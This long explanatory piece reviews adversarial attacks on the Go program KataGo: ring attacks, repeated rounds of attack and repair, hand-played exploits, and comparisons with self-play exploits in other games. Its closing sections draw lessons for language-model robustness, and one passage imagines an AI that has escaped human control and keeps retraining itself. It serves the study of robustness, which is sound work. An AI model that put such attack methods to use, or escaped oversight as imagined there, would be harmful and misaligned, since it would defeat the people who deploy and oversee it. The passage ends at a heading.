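Human robustness means that nobody can lure the program into game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. The person must avoid them deliberately. Some beginners, for example, rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can break up a ring attack by luck, but they would stop doing this as they improved.

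Training-compute robustness measures how much computing it takes to train a successful adversary. For a program with a fixed search budget, the p-level is the smallest amount of computing that could train an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of the games while using no more computing per move than the program. At p = 0.5, where the adversary has to win at least half its games, this level can't exceed the computing used to train the program, because an attacker could repeat that training. Dividing the 50% level by the program's training compute gives a relative score between 0 and 1. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack only sets an upper limit on robustness. If an adversary trained with 9% as much computing as the program wins 56% of games, the program's relative score is at most 0.09.

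Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results improve when it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare it with the rate of improvement when the program plays a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against an adversary than against the copy, the program is poor at finding its own mistakes.

### Ring positions in KataGo's training

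KataGo already started about 14% of its self-play games from positions that ordinary games rarely reach, such as the flying dagger opening. In December 2022 Wu added hand-written ring positions and started 0.08% of games from them. KataGo played both sides to the end and learned from the result whether the ring had survived. Wu added more positions as Go players online found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues call this method positional adversarial training.

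KataGo's adversarial training worked against the adversary that prompted it, though that adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. The project page *Early adversarial training* reports that a network from May 2023, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games. The original adversary never won against the defended program that Tseng and colleagues studied.

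The attackers then trained their adversary for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. With only 40 games, the true win rate at 100,000 visits could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still captured rings, but near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

By December 2023 KataGo had done more than three times as much training on ring positions as the May network. This time the attackers trained a "continuous adversary", repeatedly updating its target to KataGo's latest network. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it prepared almost the same group of stones inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer kinds of ring that still worked, which pushed the adversary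 towards a narrower method.

The team told Wu about this adversary and the gift adversary, and in February 2024 he added positions from both to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. KataGo learned these defences faster than it had learned the first one.

The attackers needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the new defence. They further trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, this time against the May 2024 network. The resulting "big" adversary builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training because games against deeper search had come to require a lot of compute.

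At 4,096 visits, the newest adversary in each case won 47% of games against the May 2023 network, 65% against the December network and 75% against the May 2024 network. A lasting repair would have lowered these rates, but the rise doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse, because each figure comes from a different adversary. The big adversary also did better against the December network than the adversary trained on that network did, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. The team guesses that the continuous adversary had found a narrow method that was hard to improve. Each win rate is therefore only a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

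### Defeats by hand

Pelrine learned both of the newer ring attacks from game records and played them without a computer's help. He played both against the December 2023 network to compare their difficulty.

He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous adversary's method against KataGo at 512 visits. He could build the right shapes, but KataGo kept defending in time. In the game he won, on 19 May 2024, he arranged for his decisive threat to have another obvious purpose, which was to cut off and capture a "tail" of stones attached to the ring. That move was valuable even without an attack on the ring. KataGo gave up the tail, then played elsewhere when it had its last chance to save the ring. When the team gave KataGo 4,096 visits in the critical position, it still chose the wrong move.

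The big adversary's method was much easier to copy. Pelrine won on his third attempt, on 4 July 2024, against KataGo at 4,096 visits. FAR AI's commentary identifies move 232 as decisive. KataGo could have attacked one of the groups surrounding its ring and forced a seki, or stand-off, which would have given it unlimited time to capture another. Instead, KataGo played elsewhere, lost the ring on move 253 and resigned.

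### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers wanted a stronger Go program and spent only a tiny share of its training on rings. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness a much higher priority in an experiment they call iterated adversarial training.

They began with the undefended network from June 2022 and the original ring adversary. In each round, they first held the adversary fixed and trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the adversary and the rest against itself, until KataGo's win rate levelled off. Then they held the new KataGo fixed and trained the adversary against it, gradually increasing KataGo's search. The improved adversary became the opponent in the next round.

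A self-play game provides training data from both players' moves, while a game against the adversary provides data only from KataGo's, so about 90% of the data came from self-play. This share was a compromise. In trial runs with a self-play share of 80% or less, KataGo often lost much of its ordinary strength, while with 95% or more, it learned to beat the adversary more slowly.

In each repair, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because games from every round stayed in its training data. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very bad Go, and it remained vulnerable at extremely low visits. The nine attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as the 282 for the nine repairs.

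The repairs also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of its games against the version that had been through nine rounds of repairs. The repaired version was still far stronger than any human.

The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat the KataGo versions from all nine rounds at 4,096 visits. These included the versions from rounds five, six and eight, against which the earlier adversaries had made little headway at 16 visits or more. Those adversaries probably struggled because they got stuck improving a poor method, not because KataGo was becoming safe.

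The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against an opponent using more than 512 visits. Including the training it inherited, it had used 26% as much computing as that KataGo. The ninth attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days.

The experiment ended with an attack, which favours the attacker. Nobody trained KataGo against the ninth adversary, and a tenth repair would probably have beaten it within a few dozen GPU-days. The team stopped because its computing budget had run out, so the result doesn't show whether a much longer series would eventually leave the attacker with no exploits to find. The amount of computing each attack used offers little guidance either, because it rose and fell from round to round and the team cut some runs short to save computing.

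### Attackers who had not followed the repairs

The nine adversaries had an unusual advantage because each had trained on the previous version of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more against the final version without access to the versions in between.

One of them, the "atari" adversary mentioned earlier, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It was trained from an early version of the original adversary, from before rings became its main method, and still learned a ring attack. After 500 GPU-days it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, which is less training than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo. The "stall" adversary, which opens the game by passing, was trained from the finished original and won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

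Both adversaries searched 600 positions a move, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but they didn't need the extra search to win. When limited to 64 positions a move, they still won more than half their games.

Nine rounds of repair therefore did protect KataGo against these new adversaries when it searched deeply. It is unclear how long that protection would last if the adversaries trained for longer, because adversaries don't improve at a steady rate. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a method that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary's results show that such methods still exist against the repaired KataGo.

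The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games against KataGo's own December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. That network had been repaired in a different way, and the adversary had never trained against it.

### The results together

In the table, extra training is the computing used after each adversary's starting point, and the share of KataGo's training also includes the computing the adversary inherited. A dash means no figure is available.

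| KataGo version | Adversary | Extra training (GPU-days) | Total as share of KataGo's training | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at the deepest search tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original | 2,223 | 10% | – | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 1,155 | 13% | – | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 1,098 | 13% | – | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
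| December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| May 2024 | Big | 293 | 9% | – | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 1,005 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 1,237 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Stall | 211 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The repaired versions all fail the test of human robustness for the same reason as the undefended one. An amateur who took over from the AI in time against the atari adversary would only have to avoid filling the ring's last liberty.

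Whether retraining made KataGo harder to attack depends on whether an adversary's training compute is measured in total or as a share of KataGo's. The ring adversaries that beat KataGo's later networks used more compute in total than the original adversary, though the gift adversary used less. But KataGo's own training had grown too. The adversary's share was 10% for the undefended network and 9% for the one from May 2024, so by the relative measure KataGo's own repairs had not made it harder to attack. The nine-round version did better against the adversary that could win at deep search, which used 26%.

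Extra search helps every version, but it helps less against the strongest adversaries than in games between two copies of the same program. The atari and gift adversaries lose effectiveness much faster as search increases, so KataGo is fairly robust to them by this measure.

### For and against the narrow reading

Someone who still considers the weakness narrow can point to how little training KataGo needed to stop each known attack. From December 2022 to May 2024, its training took roughly 18,400 GPU-days. If three in a thousand of its training games started from rings, those games used about 55 GPU-days. They reduced the original adversary's win rate from 97% to 0% and the continuous adversary's from 65% to 3%. No later adversary has matched the original's results, and the two that had not followed the repairs failed against deep search. Tseng and colleagues think that training against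 a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. They see the computation needed to find those attacks as the obstacle, so they recommend work on faster ways to train adversaries.

All but one of the successful adversaries since 2022 have captured rings, which also seems to support the narrow reading, because a single type of fault is easier to fix than an endless supply of new ones. But most of these adversaries started from one that already specialised in rings, so they were likely to find more ring attacks. Two started from the earlier stage, before rings became the main method. One of them learned another ring attack, and the other discovered the previously unknown gift attack. Two cases are too few to show how many other weaknesses KataGo has.

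Every defence failed once an attacker trained against it, which is evidence against the narrow reading. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. It is the test that matters for the prediction, because a repair that works only against earlier adversaries leaves the program exposed to anyone willing to train a new one. Training one against KataGo's May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days from a starting point the attackers already had. The December 2023 network also lost to an unaided human, who needed three attempts to beat it at a level of search far beyond what it needs to defeat professionals.

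The share of training games devoted to the weakness does not seem to be the whole problem either. KataGo's developers included rings in well under 1% of games, while Tseng and colleagues used 18% for games against an adversary, and both versions still lost to new ring attacks. The nine repairs may have been too brief, since they took just over 1% of the computing used to train the original network. Much longer training on a much wider variety of rings remains untested.

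### Many kinds of ring

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's short summary of its 2024 work, Wu explained these failures by saying that the name "ring attack" covers a huge number of different fights. Rings differ in more than their size and liberties. A ring may have no eye, a small one, or one of four or more points, which behaves differently in a fight. Its stones may be connected solidly or loosely. The fight may be a race with an outside group to fill liberties, or only about whether the ring can make eyes. Some liberties depend on a ko, and others take the opponent an extra preparatory move to fill. A ring may also contain another ring.

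Eight of these features with three possibilities each would give 3⁸, or 6,561, kinds of fight, and a group's liberties can take many more than three values. Ordinary races to capture are just as varied, and some remain difficult for professionals who have studied them all their lives. But KataGo gets constant practice at these races through self-play and very little at fights involving rings.

On this account, each ring adversary exploits only one or two of KataGo's many blind spots, so training on the positions it produces fixes those blind spots and leaves the rest.

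The nine rounds fit this description well. The first adversary kept a small living group inside the ring, and the second built a very large group there. From the fourth round to the sixth, the adversaries claimed territory first, let KataGo invade it, and then let it cut off the group that became the centre of the ring. In rounds seven and eight, the inner group contained ko fights. The ninth adversary also tried kos, then abandoned them for a tiny diamond of stones. Tseng and colleagues think these differences hardly matter to people, because someone who knows how to beat one version almost certainly knows how to beat them all.

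In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published on 23 March 2026, Wu gives an example of a shortcut that can fail in rings. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is probably false. In a ring, though, two eyes that both look false can keep the whole group alive. This shape, called a two-headed dragon, fools people at first too, but they usually understand it after an explanation and a few examples. Wu thinks neural networks rely much more on seeing enough cases of each kind.

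KataGo does learn something general about rings, but not enough to protect it. Over the first four rounds, successive versions got better at resisting the continuous adversary, which none of them had played, and then they stopped improving. Nobody appears to have published a cleaner test of Wu's account, which would be to train a network on some kinds of ring and measure its errors on kinds left out of its training.

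### KataGo since 2024

As of early December 2026, the latest published attacks on KataGo appear to be from 2024. The newest network they beat dates from May of that year, and the last dated win is Pelrine's game of 4 July against the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues reported the same results in the conference version of their study in 2025.

Even in 2024, the attackers did not test KataGo's strongest network. The project began releasing a larger, stronger design in May 2024, but adapting the attack software to it would have taken extra engineering, so the attackers used the last network of the older size.

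According to KataGo's update log for 8 April 2026, a contributor called hzy and the company ZhiziGo have trained a very strong, still larger network, which the project is starting to use for self-play. KataGo's transformer networks also came out in 2026. An attack on the 2024 network may fail against these newer ones unless it is trained further, just as the original adversary failed against the repaired versions.

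Wu said in the Go Magic interview, without giving figures, that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He also called the research problem "still unsolved" because some unusual combinations of features can still make the network fail. The improvement he described is on positions that people had already found, and the May 2024 network could handle many of those too. That network beat the continuous adversary in about 97% of games at 4,096 visits, but a newly trained adversary then beat it in 75%.

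Ordinary games can't settle the question. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using any trick of this kind. The match tested how far KataGo's normal play exceeds a top human's, and KataGo could do well or badly in it however well it handles rings.

The public record does not show whether a ring attack would beat KataGo today. The extra training, larger networks and new designs may have fixed the weakness or only moved it, as the earlier repairs did. To find out, someone would have to train a fresh adversary against a current network. KataGo's networks and the attackers' code are public, but the code would need adapting to the new designs.

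## Is the cause Go, or training by self-play?

All or nearly all of the Go engines that misjudge rings learned mainly by playing against themselves, so the fault could come from Go, from self-play, or from something broader than either. Specialists in multi-agent learning, the study of programs that learn while playing one another, already had an explanation, because they had long known that self-play can produce players that the right opponent beats easily.

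### "Textbook level material"

After the first paper appeared in 2022, a critic on Twitter wrote that it was "textbook level material" that naive self-play fails to produce unexploitable players, and that researchers had studied better methods for decades. The critic hoped others would now work on new problems instead of rediscovering known facts.

The attackers replied that a specialist might well be unsurprised, but that most of the machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail. They added that self-play was still widely used and had famous successes, such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, so its limits ought to be widely known.

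Both sides have a point. The textbook result is that self-play comes with no guarantee. That doesn't imply that a program far above human level will lose 97% of its games to an opponent that novices can beat, and the experts' wrong guesses suggest that this was hard to foresee. But if the critic is right about the cause, the weakness comes from the training method, and known alternatives might remove it.

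### Why playing yourself isn't enough

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by repeatedly finding the best reply to its current strategy. If it plays rock, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before it, so the program appears to improve, but no version is harder to beat than the first. The only unexploitable strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability.

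Remembering old opponents solves the problem. In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. If those versions mostly played rock, the best reply is paper, and once enough versions have played paper, it becomes scissors. Over time, the average approaches a third of each. Wang and colleagues mention convergence proofs of this kind as one reason people might have hoped that self-play would make programs robust.

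Go doesn't require such randomness. Both players see the whole board, so a perfect player could always choose the same move in a given position and still be impossible to exploit. The problem is that the proofs assume each step finds the best possible reply, while KataGo's training only finds somewhat better moves in the positions its own games reach. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, neither side attacks it in self-play, and training never corrects the error.

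A program can also lose knowledge it once had. As it gets stronger, its self-play games stop producing the odd positions that came up early in training, so the network is no longer trained to evaluate them correctly.

### The spinning top

A well-known theory predicts that such problems fade as players improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) arranges all the strategies in a game in the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide at middling skill and narrow at high skill.

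The argument is that people keep enjoying a game only if it rewards practice and allows different styles that counter one another. Style matters less as players improve, until the better player wins whatever the style. If that is true of Go, self-play has to deal with circles of strategies, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only while the program is weak.

The theory allows for an enormous number of cycles at lower levels of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In their proof, each player uses half the board to signal an identity through the order and placement of stones, then plays on to win or lose according to a fixed table of who should beat whom. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so Czarnecki and colleagues expect such strategies to be of middling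 skill.

The narrow upper end has no such proof. The evidence for it comes from experiments that compared about 1,000 players per game, most of them generated by running search programs at different depths. The shape appeared in every tested game that people actually play, though the Go experiment used a 3 by 3 board. Two later studies, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023), found the same shape in real-world games of chess and of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

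The ring attack fits this theory badly. In the simplest version, strategies fall into layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. KataGo beats a novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Since no strategy can lose to one in a lower layer, all three must share a layer, which puts KataGo level with a novice.

Czarnecki and colleagues recognise that real games don't fit the strict version exactly, so they offer a looser one that compares groups of strategies. The adversary doesn't refute the looser version, but a claim about groups doesn't guarantee that a strong player will beat a particular weak one.

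Their experiments were also unlikely to reveal anything like the ring attack. A 3 by 3 board has no room for a large ring with a fight inside it, and none of the 1,000 players had trained to beat one chosen opponent. Human game records also lack players trained that way. The shape may describe the opponents a player normally meets but not an opponent trained specifically to beat that player.

Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) warn that training can find very weak strategies that still beat the required opponents. They also suggest that circular relations may harm learning programs more than they harm people.

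### Exploits of other programs

If self-play is the cause, other self-play programs should have similar faults. The earliest relevant attack, by Adam Gleave and others, was on simulated humanoid robots. The attacker controlled a second robot in the same simulation and won with movements that looked random and uncoordinated.

This extends the problem well beyond board games, but the robots were far below human level. Wang and colleagues also point out that an attacker in such settings can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. Go has no equivalent, since a stone can't land slightly off target.

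The attack on a copy of AlphaZero looks closer to the KataGo result. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent against a frozen player, much as the KataGo attackers did, and let the opponent sample the victim's likely replies during its search. Their Go victim, playing without search, won every game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The opponent learned to beat this victim at every search level they tried, though it took longer when the victim searched more deeply.

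Timbers and colleagues traced those wins to the end of the game. Both players passed, and the computer's scoring gave the exploiter a win that human scoring would not have. The pass attack on KataGo worked the same way, but here the board was almost full. The researchers' best guess is that the network had seen such boards only at the very start of its self-play and had since forgotten that passing there loses.

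Search didn't always correct the network's error. The network rated the position after a pass as a certain win but gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly explored it until late in the game. In one case, the search eventually cut the estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a certain win, but passing had already collected so many visits that the program chose it anyway.

The win rates mentioned earlier, including 65% at 800 visits, come from a later version of the study. If that exploit is the same passing error, it is not evidence that AlphaZero misjudged which stones were alive. The error would still have persisted through more search than KataGo's, because the pass attack on KataGo had nearly stopped working at 16 visits. Either way, the exploit supports the idea that self-play lets knowledge decay.

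The same method gave a different result in chess, where the exploiter beat a version of the victim trained for 50,000 steps but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. This failure is better evidence of a weakness in the attack than of Go being unusually easy to exploit. The chess victim lost to stronger settings of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, so winning strategies against it existed. Timbers and colleagues think their exploiter never won often enough to learn anything.

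Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for mistakes in Go that don't involve rings. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, usually inside one side's settled territory. A program running 800 simulations per move checked that the added stones left the chance of winning about the same. With two added stones, the attack could make KataGo at 50 simulations choose a losing move in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. In one of these games, KataGo, playing Black, saved four of its own stones when it could have killed a large white group.

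Amateur players agreed in 90% of the examples that the move was obviously inferior. The method also found such positions in half of the data from NoGo, a related game that forbids captures.

This is weaker evidence than a lost match, because the attacker edits the board. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo's network sees the recent moves, so the edited record includes a pointless move that KataGo would not have played. Lan and colleagues argue that the best Go programs are superhuman at 50 simulations, while Wang and colleagues put the threshold somewhat higher. Still, the programs' mistakes are obvious to amateurs, and none of them requires a ring of stones.

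### What public play can reveal

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, trained by playing partly against its current self and partly against a pool of earlier versions. When OpenAI opened it to the public for a few days in April 2019, it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. Human players still found exploits in it, which Czarnecki and colleagues cite as an example of the weak strategies that training can produce.

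DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, played anonymously on the public ladder in 2019, so opponents could not prepare a trap. The opponents that searched hardest for its weaknesses were programs DeepMind had trained for that purpose, and AlphaStar trained against them. The public games show that AlphaStar was strong, but not how it would fare against a new attacker.

A more recent case is better documented. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent learned by plain self-play, always playing against its current version, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

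Straka and colleagues then put one frozen copy on the game's public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. The strongest group of players, those the site rated at 100 or more, lost to it 69.6% of the time.

The agent won 189 of its 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever. Mithraaaa had a long time to look for a dependable trick against an opponent that never changed, and a trick like the ring attack would probably have given Mithraaaa far more than 67 wins.

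But the agent's evaluation consists of games against people and earlier bots, roughly the kind of record KataGo had before 2022. An opponent trained to exploit the agent would be a much harder test. That test should also be fairly easy to run, because Straka and colleagues have released their code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million game turns a second on one processor.

An earlier agent for the same game shows how much the details of training matter. Its developers reported that self-play without extra rewards for intermediate progress settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Straka and colleagues managed without such rewards, but used far more training and averaged the network's weights over many recent versions. They suggest that averaging helps the agent keep its ability to play against opponents that self-play no longer produces.

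### Training against many opponents

The standard remedies try to stop a program from adapting only to its current self. Wang and colleagues listed several as possible defences for Go, including policy-space response oracles (PSRO) and the league that trained AlphaStar. PSRO keeps every earlier version, works out from their results how an ideal player would mix them, and trains the next version against that mix. A league also includes exploiters, which are trained to beat the main players so that those players learn to stop them.

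Ding's (2026) Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, compares five ways of training two-player agents in the fighting game Street Fighter II, all using the same underlying learning algorithm. The methods differ in which opponents an agent meets, how fast each side learns and how long training lasts. To test the results, a new agent trained against a frozen copy of the best player from each method, and against one that had only fought the game's built-in opponent.

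| Training method | Opponents during training | Best rating (left / right side) | Trained exploiter's win rate (left / right side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player | The game's built-in fighter | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | The other side's current version | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-speed learning | The same, but one side learns more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | All earlier versions equally | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
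| PSRO | A calculated mix of earlier versions | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | Current and earlier versions, plus exploiters | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

PSRO and the league produced much stronger fighters, but the exploiter still won at least 88% of games against each of them. The differences between methods in the last column are mostly within the variation between repeated runs. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with a simple plan of staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks.

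This test has serious limits. The game's built-in fighter is rated 1395 and 1541 on the same scale, so most of these agents lose to it. Like Gleave's humanoids, they may be exploitable only because they are weak. A win rate near 100% also doesn't show how difficult an agent was to exploit, which Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring as well.

The closest test of league training in Go is by Tseng and colleagues, who put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair, a process similar to a small league. A new adversary could still exploit it afterwards. No published work appears to have trained a superhuman Go program in a league from the start, with many exploiters trained to find different faults.

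### Poker and Stratego

Poker researchers took exploitability seriously much earlier, because a player who bluffs predictably loses money. Their main method, counterfactual regret minimisation, also uses self-play. After each round, the program calculates how much better each alternative choice would have done, called its "regret", and favours the choices with the largest accumulated regret. In two-player poker, the average of its strategies approaches unexploitable play.

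Timbers and colleagues measured the effect in Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. After 1,000 iterations of a variant called CFR+, the best possible opponent could gain about 0.00001 per game against the resulting strategy. It could gain about 2.4 per game against an agent trained by a common reinforcement-learning method, slightly more than against an agent that played at random.

When the two agents met, CFR+ won only 0.72 per game, or 30% of what the best opponent could have won. An unexploitable strategy limits a player's own losses but doesn't target the other player's mistakes. A match between strong programs can therefore fail to reveal a huge weakness in one of them, as KataGo's games against other engines did.

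Regret-based programs such as Libratus have beaten top professionals in full two-player poker. Their guarantee against exploitation weakens as the game gets larger, because the program has to simplify the game or rely on estimates. Timbers and colleagues note that a simple search built for poker could exploit a surprising number of winners of the annual computer poker competition. Wang and colleagues doubt that the standard regret-based method would scale to the number of positions in Go.

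DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, uses a method that scales better. It adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy, which prevents endless cycling between strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors. Once learning settles, the program adopts the new strategy as its reference and repeats the process. DeepNash reached the level of top human players in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go. The game is too large for anyone to calculate how exploitable DeepNash is.

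Newer results make the difference between self-play and its alternatives less clear. Straka and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Max Rudolph and others that compared exploitability on standard benchmark games with hidden information, which are small enough for exploitability to be measured. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of actions that turned out well, matched or beat PSRO and regret-based methods when the researchers tuned it carefully and added a simple regulariser, a term that discourages extreme strategies. Perhaps careful tuning matters more than keeping a population of opponents, but nobody has shown that this result holds in a game as large as Go.

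No training method protects against every kind of attack. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, let an attacker remove legal actions from self-play agents in small poker variants and grid games. In the largest poker game, the victim normally lost 0.09 per hand. It lost 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove. The attack also hurt agents trained with fictitious self-play, and continued training did not restore their performance.

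This differs from facing an opponent who plays by the rules. Even a perfect player does worse without its best moves, so the losses may not come from mistakes. Kujur's results show how much these agents depend on a few decisions, but they are weak evidence about why KataGo misjudges a ring.

### How far the blame extends

The best argument for blaming Go is that the clearest cases all come from it. The published examples of a beginner-level adversary reliably beating a clearly superhuman player all seem to involve Go programs, while the exploited robots and Street Fighter agents were weak. Go may also make such failures easier to find, because one misjudged group can decide a game and the board has room for very unusual groups.

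However, the explanation for the failures is not specific to Go. Two copies of a program can share a mistake in any game, and playing each other won't correct it. This explanation predicts failures like the AlphaZero copy's apparent forgetting and the exploits in Dota 2. Few researchers have trained exploiters against superhuman AIs in other games, so the lack of examples there is weak evidence that those AIs are safe.

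Self-play can't be the only cause either, since the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games also misjudged rings. The more general cause is training on the positions that competent players usually reach. Self-play is an important example because the program constantly faces an opponent, which makes it seem to have already met every serious challenge.

On this evidence, the exploits can still be described as narrow artifacts of how these programs were trained. This description applies beyond Go and beyond self-play in the strict sense, but the experiments so far cover only agents in games with clear rules and a clear winner. Training an adversary against a superhuman player of another game would test whether Go is special. Attacking a strong Go program that had faced a varied league from the beginning would test whether the training method is at fault.

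## What can a weakness in Go show about other AI systems?

The exploits described so far all come from games, but the attackers presented theirs as a warning about AI in general. In a report on the attempts to defend KataGo, Scientific American asked whether the first exploit was a one-off or a sign of a basic weakness in other seemingly superhuman systems. The answer depends partly on whether robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than elsewhere.

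### Go as the easy case

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. If even KataGo failed, they reasoned, many other kinds of systems would probably be vulnerable too. KataGo was far better than any person at its task, whereas the language models of 2023 were still worse than people at many of theirs. It had also trained against opponents that were always trying to beat it, and its tree search let it check each move before playing. Tseng and colleagues added that an opponent in Go has few legal moves and that playing well doesn't conflict with playing safely. If nobody can make strongly superhuman programs robust in such a self-contained game, they argue, doing so in open-ended applications will probably be harder still.

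KataGo is undoubtedly strong, but that makes Go an easy case for robustness only if strength makes a system more robust. The experiments suggest that it helps surprisingly little, which weakens the argument that less capable systems in other fields must be even easier to exploit. The results do refute the hope that such flaws disappear once a system becomes good enough at its task.

Strength and safety are also more closely linked in Go than in most fields. Judging which groups will live is the skill that wins ordinary games, and it would also have saved KataGo's rings. A language model's knowledge of biology does not help it in the same way to refuse a dangerous request about biology. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models score up to 60% above PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, yet the institute's testers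 found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. In this respect safety is easier to achieve in Go, so KataGo's failure is more surprising than a language model's.

The limit on legal moves in Go restricts an attacker less than it seems to. A player never has more than 362 choices on a turn, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, compared with about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word messages from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. An attacker with more than a hundred moves to play therefore has many options. Go does favour the defender in other ways, since the rules fix exactly what each move does, both players see the whole board, and a deep enough search gives the true result. A language model reading an email from a stranger has none of these advantages.

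Good play and safe play do not conflict for a perfect player. In image recognition, Dimitris Tsipras and others showed in 2019, in a simplified setting, that accuracy and safety from attack can conflict. A detail that usually points to the right answer may be easy for an attacker to alter, and a classifier that ignores it is safer but makes more mistakes on ordinary images. DensePure, a leading defence from 2022 with mathematical guarantees, classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, a level that unprotected classifiers had reached in 2018.

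Real Go programs also lose some ordinary strength when they are trained to resist attacks, because their networks and training time are limited. The nine rounds of repairs reduced KataGo's ordinary strength somewhat, but it still lost to a new ring attack, so a conflict between strength and resistance to attacks does not explain the failure.

### Frozen copies and narrow training

KataGo did not change while the attackers practised against it. Wang and colleagues defend this condition on the grounds that developers commonly deploy a model with fixed weights after training it. The condition holds for any language model that people can download, and for hosted models between updates.

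The weaknesses of Go programs are hard to compare with those of people. In the forum discussion *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy*, one participant imagines a program that plays a Go professional, then travels back in time to play the same person again, millions of times. Someone who studied those games might or might not find a blind spot that the professional had never noticed, and the participant does not claim to know. As far as the participant knew, the only way to protect an AI against an adversary was to have it play that adversary many times, and a different adversary could still succeed afterward, whereas people usually need only an explanation and a few examples.

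Gwern argued that the frozen victim is bad news for safety. The developers of a trustworthy model will keep it stable and make it widely available, so attackers can practise on it for as long as they like, and they may need to succeed only once. An AI that had escaped human control and kept training new versions of itself would not give its opponents a fixed copy to practise on. On this view, attackers will face a frozen target, the condition that seems to make the Go result artificial, more often with well-behaved systems than with dangerous ones.

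Go programs also learn from an unusually narrow source, since nearly all of KataGo's training came from its own games. Language models learn from a wide variety of human writing, and their developers then train them against people who try to mislead them. That should leave fewer of the gaps that self-play leaves. But image classifiers learn from photographs that people have labelled, and researchers have been able to fool them since 2013 by making tiny changes to the images. Narrow training may explain why KataGo misjudges rings in particular, but other kinds of training have not prevented comparable errors.

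### A thousand times too small?

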